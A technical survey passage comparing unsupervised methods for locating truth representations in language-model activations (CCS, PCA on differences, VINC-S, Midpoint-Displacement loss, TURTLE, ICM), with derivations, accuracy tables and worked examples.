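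*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant that centres the differences between positive and negative examples, then uses labelled examples to set the sign at each layer. If every difference runs from negative to positive, centring removes the average difference between the two classes. A rival method uses that average as its direction, and the paper cites a report that this method often recovers directions better than PCA. Centring may partly explain PCA's weaker results.

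### How much the contrast pairs contribute

Scott Emmons (2023) argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the special loss of CCS cannot be the main reason for its accuracy, because PCA does nearly as well. Emmons used figures that Burns and colleagues had published. In the version of their paper he used, CCS averaged 71.2% and PCA on differences averaged 69.2%, which is 97% of CCS's accuracy. The revised version raises PCA to 70.1%. The table gives the revised accuracies in percent.

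| Model | CCS | PCA on differences | Bimodal salience search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

A ratio of raw accuracies makes PCA and CCS look closer than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. PCA's margin above 50% is about 91% of CCS's on the older figures and 95% on the revised ones, which still supports Emmons. But these figures are averages, and on T0 PCA scores 12 points lower than CCS.

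The last column of the table is another loss from Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction along which the displacements form two tight groups. With $z_i = \theta \cdot d_i$, it minimises

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}\{z_i : z_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{z_i : z_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{z_i\}}.$$

The ratio is near 0 for two tight groups on either side of zero and about 0.73 for a single bell-shaped cloud centred on zero. Burns and colleagues designed it to fix a weakness of PCA. A network can stretch its activations in one direction and undo the stretch at the next layer without changing its output, so variance alone is a poor guide to a direction's importance in the network. Stretching a direction leaves the ratio unchanged. On T0, this loss beats PCA by almost 14 points, but it has no exact solution, so Burns and colleagues run it from 20 random starts.

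Like CCS, PCA and bimodal salience search are robust to misleading prompts, so this robustness is not specific to the CCS loss. When Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question, PCA's average accuracy went from 70.1% to 70.0%. On UnifiedQA, the only model whose own answers became much worse, PCA's accuracy fell 2.1 points and that of bimodal salience search rose 3.4 points.

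Emmons suggests that the remaining gap between CCS and PCA might come from the constant $b$, which CCS can adjust and PCA lacks. The constant cannot explain the gap by shifting the cut-off, because $b$ cancels when CCS compares the two texts of a pair. It could still matter by changing which $\theta$ training finds.

PCA and CCS also have more in common than their formulas suggest. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the scores $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi_i^+$ and $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi_i^-$. The quantity that PCA maximises is then

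$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i^2 + y_i^2) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i.$$

The first part grows as scores move away from zero, much like the confidence term of CCS. The second part adds to the total when the two scores of a pair have opposite signs, much like the consistency term. For the cats question, with scores of 3 and −1, the first part contributes 10 and the second adds 6. For the prime question, with scores of 2.2 and 1.8, the first part contributes 8.08 but the second subtracts 7.92. Emmons credits Nora Belrose with this decomposition, which EleutherAI later used to argue that PCA on differences is better motivated theoretically than it seems.

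The decomposition narrows Emmons's conclusion. PCA's success shows that the particular formula of CCS is unnecessary, but negation consistency may still be needed, because PCA contains a version of it. Fry and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the contrast pairs matter, since even random directions averaged 63.9%.

PCA also gives spread and consistency equal weight, so a large spread can make up for a complete lack of consistency. Suppose the two scores of a pair are unrelated along one direction, and each has a variance of 10. The displacements then have a variance of 20. Along a second direction, the scores are exact opposites, as they should be for truth, but each has a variance of only 2. The displacements then have a variance of 8, so PCA picks the first direction.

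### The Midpoint-Displacement loss

Fry and colleagues wanted to know what CCS actually optimises. They suspected that the sigmoid makes it trade wide displacements against small midpoints, and their Midpoint-Displacement loss states this trade directly:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2, \qquad \sigma_d^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i + y_i)^2,$$

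where $\theta$ has length one and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The displacement term $\sigma_d^2$ is the average squared margin. Its coefficient is never positive, so larger margins lower the loss unless $\lambda = 1$. The midpoint term $\sigma_m^2$ uses the sum of a pair's scores, which is twice the score of its midpoint, and is zero when every pair lies symmetrically around zero.

At $\lambda = 0$ the loss is $-\sigma_d^2$, and minimising it is the same as PCA on differences. At $\lambda = 1$ only the midpoints count, and a direction along which no activation varies has the lowest possible loss. Multiplying out the squares shows what happens in between:

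$$L_{\text{MD}} = (2\lambda - 1)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i^2 + y_i^2) + \frac{2}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i.$$

The second part is lowest when the scores of a pair have large opposite values, and it doesn't depend on $\lambda$. Spread lowers the loss when $\lambda$ is below one half and raises it when $\lambda$ is above.

To find the setting closest to CCS, Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes for each model and dataset and searched for the $\lambda$ whose direction had the highest average cosine similarity to them. The best $\lambda$ was at least 0.9 in every case and above 0.97 in 17 of 20. Its direction had an average similarity of 0.63 to the CCS probes, not far below the 0.78 between different CCS probes. PCA often reached similar accuracy to CCS with a very different direction, and its average similarity to the CCS probes was only 0.17.

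With $\lambda = 0.98$, the displacement term has a weight of only 0.02, but it still matters. The loss is below zero only if

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda},$$

which here means that the midpoint term must be smaller than about 2% of the displacement term. CCS therefore seems to resemble a loss that first requires near-perfect consistency and only then looks for spread. On the training data, this is easier to achieve than it sounds. Fry and colleagues trained on 600 pairs, and a UnifiedQA activation has 1,024 numbers, so there are at least 424 independent directions along which every training midpoint is exactly zero. The small displacement term can choose among them. On new pairs, the midpoints along the chosen direction need not be zero.

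The invented example shows what can go wrong when there are fewer directions to choose from. Along its truth direction, $\sigma_d^2$ is 8.08 and $\sigma_m^2$ is 10, because the prime and hot dog questions have midpoints far from zero. The loss is therefore $18.08\lambda - 8.08$, which is positive when $\lambda$ is above about 0.45. The direction that reads only the first number of each activation then has a lower loss of zero, even though normalisation has made that number zero in every activation.

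### Choosing the setting with labels

Fry and colleagues compared the losses on IMDB film reviews, Amazon product reviews, AG News topics, BoolQ and RTE. The table shows average test accuracy across these five datasets, in percent. "CCS-like λ" is the value that best imitates CCS, and "best λ" is the value with the highest accuracy on labelled training data.

| Activations | Random | CCS | PCA | CCS-like λ | Best λ | Supervised |
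|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

PCA's average accuracy is two points higher than CCS's here, the reverse of the order in Burns and colleagues. The lead comes from two of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, PCA scores 78.0% and CCS 52.3%, and on AG News with DeBERTa, PCA scores 82.5% and CCS 50.0%. Without these two, CCS would lead by almost a point. PCA does much worse than CCS on other combinations, such as Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, where it scores 76.8% and CCS 94.0%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to which method will work on a new dataset.

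The search that used labels to reach 75.6% often chose a $\lambda$ near 0, where the loss is practically PCA, or near 1, where it resembles CCS. The advantage of the best $\lambda$ may therefore come from little more than using labels to choose between two existing methods. Choosing whichever of CCS and PCA has the higher test accuracy for each combination gives an average of 75.5%.

For DeBERTa on AG News, the loss scores 82.5% with $\lambda = 0$ and 50.0% with the value that imitates CCS. Someone without labels could not choose between these values by comparing their losses directly, because $\lambda$ changes the loss itself. Fry and colleagues suggest deriving $\lambda$ from statistics of the data, finding a value that works across datasets, or using a few labelled examples.

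They conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, not the exact loss. This agrees with Emmons for average results, but on individual datasets the choice of loss can still determine whether a probe is good or useless.

### Paraphrases and optional labels: VINC and VINC-S

EleutherAI's follow-up to CCS starts from PCA on differences and gives each of its parts an adjustable weight. VINC stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance, and the S in VINC-S for supervision. The method uses several wordings of every statement. For each pair, it averages the activations of all the "Yes" wordings into one centre and those of all the "No" wordings into another. Let $\bar x_i$ and $\bar y_i$ be the scores of these two centres. VINC-S then maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

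$$\alpha\,[\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar y)] \;-\; \beta\,W \;-\; 2\gamma\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x, \bar y) \;+\; \delta\,S.$$

The variance term, with weight $\alpha$, favours directions along which scores vary widely between questions. It serves the same purpose as the confidence term in CCS.

In the invariance term, $W$ measures how much the scores vary among wordings of the same statement. This variance is averaged over statements, separately for "Yes" and "No" texts, and the two averages are added. The term has a minus sign, so it penalises a probe whose scores change with the wording. The rationale is that someone who believes a statement should also believe a paraphrase of it.

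The negative covariance term, with weight $\gamma$, encourages negation consistency by rewarding directions along which a high score for one answer goes with a low score for the other.

The supervision term $S$ requires some labelled examples. It is the variance between two points, the mean score of the true texts and the mean score of the false ones, so it grows with the square of the gap between them. Setting $\delta = 0$ removes this term and leaves VINC, which needs labels only to determine whether high scores mean true or false.

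Each quantity is quadratic in $\theta$, so the PCA argument applies again, and the best direction is the eigenvector of a combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Some of the eigenvalues can be negative, so "largest" means most positive, not furthest from zero. Two familiar methods are special cases. Weighting variance and negative covariance equally, with no other terms, gives PCA on differences, here applied to the centres. Using only the supervised term gives the direction between the mean true and mean false activations.

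EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers, with its best settings and one standard template around the paraphrases. The difference between class means reached 0.63, and PCA on differences reached 0.611.

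The improvement is small, and part of it may be luck, because 0.648 is the best result from a sweep over many settings. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". It also mentions a weakness of the test: the probes read activations at the appended answer, a position that fine-tuning did not cover.

The variance term mattered, although the team had suspected it was useless because it lacked a principled justification. The negative covariance term was harmful on average across all layers. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, and the supervision term was no better than the variance term, possibly a little worse. A rule from Mallen and colleagues selects the earliest layer where the probe gets close to its best performance on familiar data. At that layer, all settings that included the variance term worked well.

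These findings agree with Schouten and Bloem's ablation of CCS, in which the confidence term mattered more than the consistency term. The findings fit less well with the remedy Schouten and Bloem propose.

### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to compare the sum of a pair's scores with the size of the scores themselves. Their ratio form minimises

$$R(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i + y_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + y_i^2)} = 1 + \frac{2\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + y_i^2)}.$$

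$R$ is 0 if the two scores of every pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are equal. A pair with scores of 0.02 and 0.03 along an uninformative direction is almost perfectly consistent by CCS's consistency term, but its ratio is 1.92. The cats question, with scores of 3 and −1 along the truth direction, has a ratio of 0.4. The ratio therefore ranks the two pairs correctly, unlike the original consistency term.

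The difference form subtracts instead of dividing:

$$\sum_i (x_i + y_i)^2 - \sum_i (x_i^2 + y_i^2) = 2\sum_i x_i y_i.$$

In the difference form, the spread cancels, leaving only the product of the two scores. Minimising this is equivalent to minimising the Midpoint-Displacement loss at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, or VINC with only the negative covariance term and one wording per statement. The difference form is therefore halfway between PCA and a loss that depends only on midpoints. Doubling all the scores along a direction quadruples the loss, so among equally consistent directions, the difference form favours the one with larger scores, while the ratio form gives them the same loss.

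Both forms are eigenproblems, like PCA, and neither needs a setting like $\lambda$. Schouten and Bloem tested them on the same Llama-2-7B activations as CCS. The table compares some of the accuracies, in percent, with those of the 30 CCS runs.

| Dataset and token | CCS lowest | CCS median | CCS highest | PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
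| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Amazon, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| SNLI, full stop | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The new forms match CCS almost exactly where CCS gives the same result from every start. When CCS's results vary between starts, the new forms score between its best and worst runs, so they are more predictable but not always better. On SNLI at the answer token, both forms score below the CCS median, the ratio form by 13 points.

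PCA fails badly on three datasets when the probe uses activations at the full stop. On "cities", a set of statements about which country a city is in, its accuracy drops from 99% at the answer token to 51%. The second principal component of the same displacements classifies 97% of the pairs correctly, so the activations at the full stop still contain the answer. The second component reaches 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth reaches 94% for comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think the top component here is probably a direction with high variance overall, which is the weakness that the decomposition of PCA predicts. Subtracting or dividing by the total variance makes the truth direction rank first again.

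PCA can work on full-stop activations, as it did when Vicidomini got an AUROC of 0.938 on well-known facts, though with another model and other pairs. Emmons had suggested looking at several principal components instead of one. The figures for "cities" support this, but knowing to use the second component requires labels. Canavan and colleagues still use only the first component in their PCA baseline.

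The success of the difference form is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's finding that the negative covariance term is harmful, since the two are the same quantity. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of question at one middle layer. EleutherAI tested whether the probe transferred to harder questions and to a character who gives wrong answers, and averaged over all layers, including any where truth is weakly represented and other features may produce opposite scores. Neither team ran the other's test, so the difference form's match with CCS is well supported for accuracy within a dataset, at one layer of one model, but remains open for transfer.

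Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to separate two meanings of "truth direction". A classifier needs the direction perpendicular to the plane that best divides true from false, while editing the model's state requires the direction along which shifting an activation makes the model treat a true statement as false. These directions can differ if truth is correlated with another feature. However, calculating the first from the sums of paired activations and the second from their differences gives the same set of directions in opposite order once the total variance is taken into account.

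### Eigenvalues as a check on the dataset

An eigenproblem returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If the two texts in every pair differ in only one respect, and the model represents that difference along one direction, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem see this pattern for Amazon reviews. For SNLI the eigenvalues decline gradually, and in general they are more evenly spread for the datasets on which CCS is unreliable. This suggests that the data contribute to CCS's instability, in addition to the random starts.

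Schouten and Bloem examine COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, in the most detail. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the model must choose the more likely one. CCS reached 68% accuracy in its best run but usually did little better than guessing. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, so they looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along the first direction.

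They found that this direction followed sentiment. In one question, a host served dinner to his guests, and the two possible effects are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The option with hungry guests scored 3.2 and the one with gracious guests scored −2.3. In another question, the smoke alarm went off, and "I burnt my dinner" scored far above "I lit a candle". The unpleasant option scored higher in both questions, although it is the correct answer only in the second. Scores were close to zero when the options differed little in sentiment, as in a question where a baby is wailing and either the mother picks it up or it crawls to her.

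The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs. So the model did represent something close to the correct answer, but the pairs differed more strongly in sentiment. PCA on differences shows the same pattern. Its first component was 54% accurate and its second was 71% accurate.

However, a single large eigenvalue would not have guaranteed that the probe tracked truth. If the two options had differed only in sentiment, there would have been one large eigenvalue, but the probe would still have followed sentiment. Schouten and Bloem recognised the feature by reading the extreme examples, which takes some human judgement but doesn't require knowing the right answers.

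## Searching for labels instead of a direction

CCS and the variance losses first find a direction, then label each pair by the sign of its score. Several other methods instead start by proposing a label for every example. They train a classifier on these labels and score the whole assignment by how well the classifier learns it. An assignment that follows a real feature of the activations should be easier to learn than a random one. These methods rely on truth being the easiest feature to learn.

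### Almost every assignment fits

A classifier's errors on its own training labels are useless for choosing between assignments. Suppose there are $n$ pairs whose displacements are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Write an assignment as a list of signs $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each +1 or −1. Because the displacements are independent, the equations

$$\theta \cdot d_i = s_i \qquad \text{for every } i$$

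have a solution whatever the signs are. That solution puts every pair on its assigned side with a margin of exactly 1. A linear probe can therefore separate all $2^n$ assignments perfectly, including the correct one, its reverse and every random one.

Normalisation hardly changes this. It makes the displacements add up to zero, so at most $n - 1$ of them can be independent, and the scores $\theta \cdot d_i$ must add up to zero too. This excludes the two assignments that give every pair the same sign. If the displacements have no other dependencies, the remaining $2^n - 2$ assignments are all still possible. For the 600 pairs that Fry and colleagues trained on, that is more than $10^{180}$ assignments.

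Adding pairs reduces the share of separable assignments only slowly. According to a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, if the displacements have no special arrangement, half of all assignments are still separable when there are twice as many pairs as numbers in an activation. The four invented questions are an extreme exception because their displacements all lie along one line, so a probe can produce only two of the 16 assignments, the correct one and its reverse.

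Choosing between labellings therefore requires a criterion other than training error. The usual candidates are the margin, a penalty on long weight vectors (regularisation) and the error on held-out examples. For example, suppose two pairs have displacements (4, 1) and (4, −1). If both pairs get a plus, the best direction is (1, 0), with a margin of 4. If the first gets a plus and the second a minus, the best direction is (0, 1), with a margin of only 1.

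Regularisation also favours the first assignment, because $\theta$ needs a length of only 0.25 to give both pairs a score of 1 on their assigned sides, compared with 1 for the second assignment. Held-out error favours the first assignment too, because a probe trained on the first pair alone points along (4, 1), which gives the second pair a score of 15 and so predicts a plus. All three criteria select the assignment that follows the larger difference between the texts, whether or not that difference has to do with truth.

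### HUME and TURTLE

The most developed versions of this search come from image recognition. Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, start from the observation that a linear classifier can learn many human categories, such as birds and cats, from the activations of almost any good image model. Their method, HUME, looks for a labelling $\tau$ with this property by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

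$$\min_\tau \sum_{x \in \text{test}} L\bigl(\hat f_\tau(x), \tau(x)\bigr), \qquad \hat f_\tau = \arg\min_f \sum_{x \in \text{train}} L\bigl(f(x), \tau(x)\bigr).$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains a linear classifier on part of the data with the proposed labels. The outer problem scores the labelling by the classifier's loss $L$ on the rest of the data. HUME cannot try every labelling, so it generates labels with a second linear model and adjusts that model's weights to lower the held-out loss.

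A single set of activations might make some irrelevant labelling easy to learn. HUME therefore generates labels from one image model's activations and tests them on another's, assuming that quirks of one model will not carry over to the other. It also uses an entropy term to reward labellings whose classes are about equally common, because otherwise it could put every image in one class, which any classifier learns perfectly.

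On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, HUME's objective had a correlation of 0.93 with a labelling's distance from the human labelling, so labellings that were easier to learn tended to be more accurate. On STL-10, another image set, HUME beat a classifier trained with correct labels by 5%, but the comparison favours HUME because the supervised classifier used only one of the two sets of activations.

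Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, analyse what the two-level objective rewards. They simplify it to two classes, labels that a linear classifier can separate, and the same data for training and scoring. Gradient descent on such data keeps lengthening the classifier's weight vector, while its direction drifts towards the one with the largest margin. After many steps, the loss of a labelling satisfies

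$$L(\tau) \ge g(\tau)\,\lVert w_{\text{SVM}}(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is a positive factor and $w_{\text{SVM}}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on its assigned side. The length of that vector is one divided by the margin, so a labelling with a small margin cannot have a low loss. The inequality doesn't prove the converse, and Gadetsky and colleagues call their result "rather informal" because it applies the long-run behaviour of gradient descent to a finite number of steps.

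Their method, TURTLE, builds on this result and maximises the margin directly, in the activations of one or more models at once. Using the same data at both levels also makes it faster. Once the inner classifier has minimised the loss, a small change in its weights hardly affects it, so TURTLE can skip the slow calculation of how those weights respond to changes in the labels. It runs more than ten times as fast as HUME.

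Gadetsky and colleagues tested TURTLE on 26 image datasets. Using activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, TURTLE matched the average accuracy that CLIP reaches when given descriptions of the classes. Adding activations from a second model, DINOv2, put TURTLE 4 to 9 points ahead, depending on the size of the CLIP model. TURTLE came within 3 points of a supervised probe on five datasets but did badly on some others. In one comparison on types of car, it scored 32.6%, while three methods that used class descriptions scored between 57% and 62%.

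These results make the principle credible, but they concern images, where people usually label the main subject. The truth of a sentence may be a much smaller part of what a language model represents about it.

### Roger's cross-validation probe

In 2025 Fabien Roger, who co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a similar search on language model activations. In a comment on the paper's announcement, he describes choosing, from all logically consistent sets of labels, the one with the lowest cross-validation error. Cross-validation splits the examples into several parts, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every part has been tested on. The consistency requirement prevents the search from marking contradictory statements as both true.

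Roger trained strongly regularised linear probes on 100 unlabelled inputs, using the last position at layer 33 of Llama 2 13B, and tested them on another 100 inputs. An activation in this model has 5,120 numbers, so without regularisation a probe could have fitted nearly any labelling of the training set. On standard truth-probing datasets, the method recovered about 100% of the gap between a baseline and the supervised ceiling.

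These were the first settings Roger tried, so tuning probably didn't produce the result. Roger still used labels at the end, to score each probe in whichever orientation was more accurate. The method failed on AG News, a news topic dataset, and Roger suspects that an odd prompt format made truth less prominent. CCS had also failed on this dataset with DeBERTa.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

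Roger's probe adapts a method that does not use activations at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, search for labels that a language model can predict from one another. Their method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Each example $x_i$ is a claim followed by words such as "I think this Claim is", and its label $y_i$ is "True" or "False". The mutual predictability of a labelled set $D$ is

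$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a label after reading all the other examples and their labels in its prompt. This is cross-validation with one example left out at a time, except that the model learns from its prompt instead of through training. A variant for large datasets makes the resemblance closer. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one of them and relabels the part left out.

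Mutual predictability has a familiar degenerate solution. If every label is "True", the model can easily predict each one from the rest. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$,

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be labelled "True" without contradiction. Neither can the claims that response A is better than response B and that B is better than A.

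The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions weak. The count includes each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so one contradiction lowers $U$ by 2, as much as a drop of 0.04 in $\mathcal{P}$ would. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that maximising $U$ alone leaves many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

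The search starts by randomly labelling a few examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks a new example or returns to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the current labelled examples. If this creates a contradiction between two claims, the search tries the consistent ways of labelling them and keeps the one with the highest score $U$. It always accepts a change that raises $U$, and accepts one that lowers $U$ with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta < 0$ is the change in $U$ and $T$ is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds.

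This rule favours easy examples. Suppose a new label leaves the other predictions unchanged, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Its log probability is about −0.105, so with $\alpha = 50$ the score falls by 5.3. The search accepts such a label 59% of the time at the first step and about 5% of the time at step 100. For a label with a probability of 0.6, the figures are 8% and less than one in a million. In practice, a new label can make the others more predictable, which makes the search more likely to accept it.

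The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models that learned from different sets of labels, either through fine-tuning or from examples in their prompts. The CCS figures are again for the best layer and orientation.

| Task | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths solutions) | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
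| Alpaca (better of two responses) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Gender of a blog's author | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The reference labels come from the benchmarks, except on Alpaca, where they come from individual crowd workers. ICM nearly matches them on three tasks and beats them on Alpaca. Human annotators were right about the author's gender only 60% of the time, so the model's ability on that task could not have come from their labels. The gap between ICM and CCS doesn't show that either loss is better, because ICM uses the whole language model while CCS fits one linear probe to fixed activations.

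The paper also compares ICM's labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels, so ICM's mistakes seem to be systematic and to fit the model's concept of the task. This helps when that concept is nearly right, but it also means that a coherent set of labels can contain systematic errors.

The paper shows where the method must fail by defining a good poem as one that mentions the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The search can also find a pattern where no right answer exists. Another commenter on the announcement ran it on everyday moral dilemmas and prompted the system at intervals to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, it had settled on contrasting restraint and self-care with assertiveness and duty.

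In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such searches work. They define coherence as the log probability of all the labels together, which is the log probability of the first label, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. Maximising coherence favours labellings that have a short description under the pretrained model. They prove that, among methods of this type that also use some labelled data, taking the prior from the best available approximation to the process that produced the correct labels maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such approximation in practice, so the guarantee depends on how well the model already predicts correct answers.

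ICM instead conditions each label on all the others. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to two claims both being true and 0.1 to both being false. Each label then predicts the other perfectly, so both assignments have a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible value. Their joint log probabilities differ, at about −0.1 and −2.3.

### Which ingredients matter

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi, Roger and colleagues tested simpler methods that use only parts of ICM. The simplest puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Even wrongly labelled examples show a model what kind of task it is doing and what form the answers take.

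Two other parts of the method accounted for most of the rest. One is bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the prompt for the next. The other is logical consistency. For each problem, the method marks the answer the model is most confident in as true, along with any answers that agree with it, and marks the others as false. On Alpaca, this means comparing two opposite claims instead of judging each separately, as a CCS probe compares the two texts of a pair.

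Bootstrapping and consistency together recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on consistent zero-shot labels, which need no examples, came almost as close to the result with correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Restricting the bootstrap to confident predictions, to imitate ICM's preference for easy examples, made little difference after more than one round.

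None of these simpler methods explicitly optimises mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still increase it, because the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. The results therefore suggest that ICM's elaborate search is unnecessary, but they don't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant. Roger became "more skeptical" that mutual predictability was essential. The commenter who tried the moral dilemmas had also found that consistency and the words naming the task, such as "truthfulness", were much larger factors.

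However, ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is not a fully unsupervised result. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that its consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. The rule required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If the model correctly labels London as wrong, the rule marks the others as wrong too, even if the model could not have classified them on its own.

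The team also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. The search also takes a lot of computation. Every candidate label requires a new prediction for each example already in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Anthropic likewise reports that bootstrapping often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

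Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved models fine-tuned on correct labels by about 10 points, but improved the unsupervised methods much less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training sets add new knowledge to a model, while the unsupervised methods only bring out knowledge the model already has. The datasets were all favourable, with roughly balanced labels and an objective answer to every question. The team found much worse performance under more realistic conditions.

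The same follow-up compared Roger's probe with CCS on several datasets. The two did about equally well, and Roger's probe was often very close to the supervised ceiling. The team also tested PCA but advises against using those results because some runs contained bugs. Roger concluded that the label search amounts to margin maximisation, much like the confidence term of CCS. On this evidence, searching over labels directly has no advantage over the CCS loss when the dataset is easy.

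### Orientation as the last bit

An assignment for $n$ pairs consists of $n$ bits, but margin and held-out error can determine at most $n - 1$ of them. The last bit is the orientation, because reversing every label leaves the margins and errors unchanged. The same problem is larger for HUME and TURTLE, because there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten unnamed groups of images to ten class names. Gadetsky and colleagues use the correct labels to find the best match.

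Most truth-probing studies use labels here too. EleutherAI suggests choosing the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the training set. *How well do truth probes generalise* reports in a footnote that its unsupervised methods used labels to choose the sign and, on some datasets, to select one true and one false answer per question.

If a probe is good, a few labels are enough to tell which end of its direction means "true". Suppose a probe separates 80% of pairs correctly, and a researcher picks the orientation that agrees with most of a random labelled sample. Five labels give the right orientation about 94% of the time, and eleven about 99%. If the probe separates only 60% of pairs correctly, eleven labels give the right orientation about 75% of the time. The labels have to come from questions that someone can answer, so using the same orientation on harder questions assumes that the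 same end still means "true" there.

The conjunction method of Burns and colleagues needs no labels because "and", unlike negation, treats true and false differently. They add that when the probe puts A and B on opposite sides, "A or B" must be true, just as "A and B" must be false. The two compounds should therefore land on opposite sides, and if they don't, the probe is not tracking the truth of compound sentences.

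Normalisation could spoil this test. CCS subtracts the average activation of each group of texts. Conjunctions of opposite statements are all false, so subtracting their average would remove much of the signal the test relies on. A researcher could avoid this by reusing the averages from the simple statements, or by including conjunctions of statements that the probe classifies the same way.

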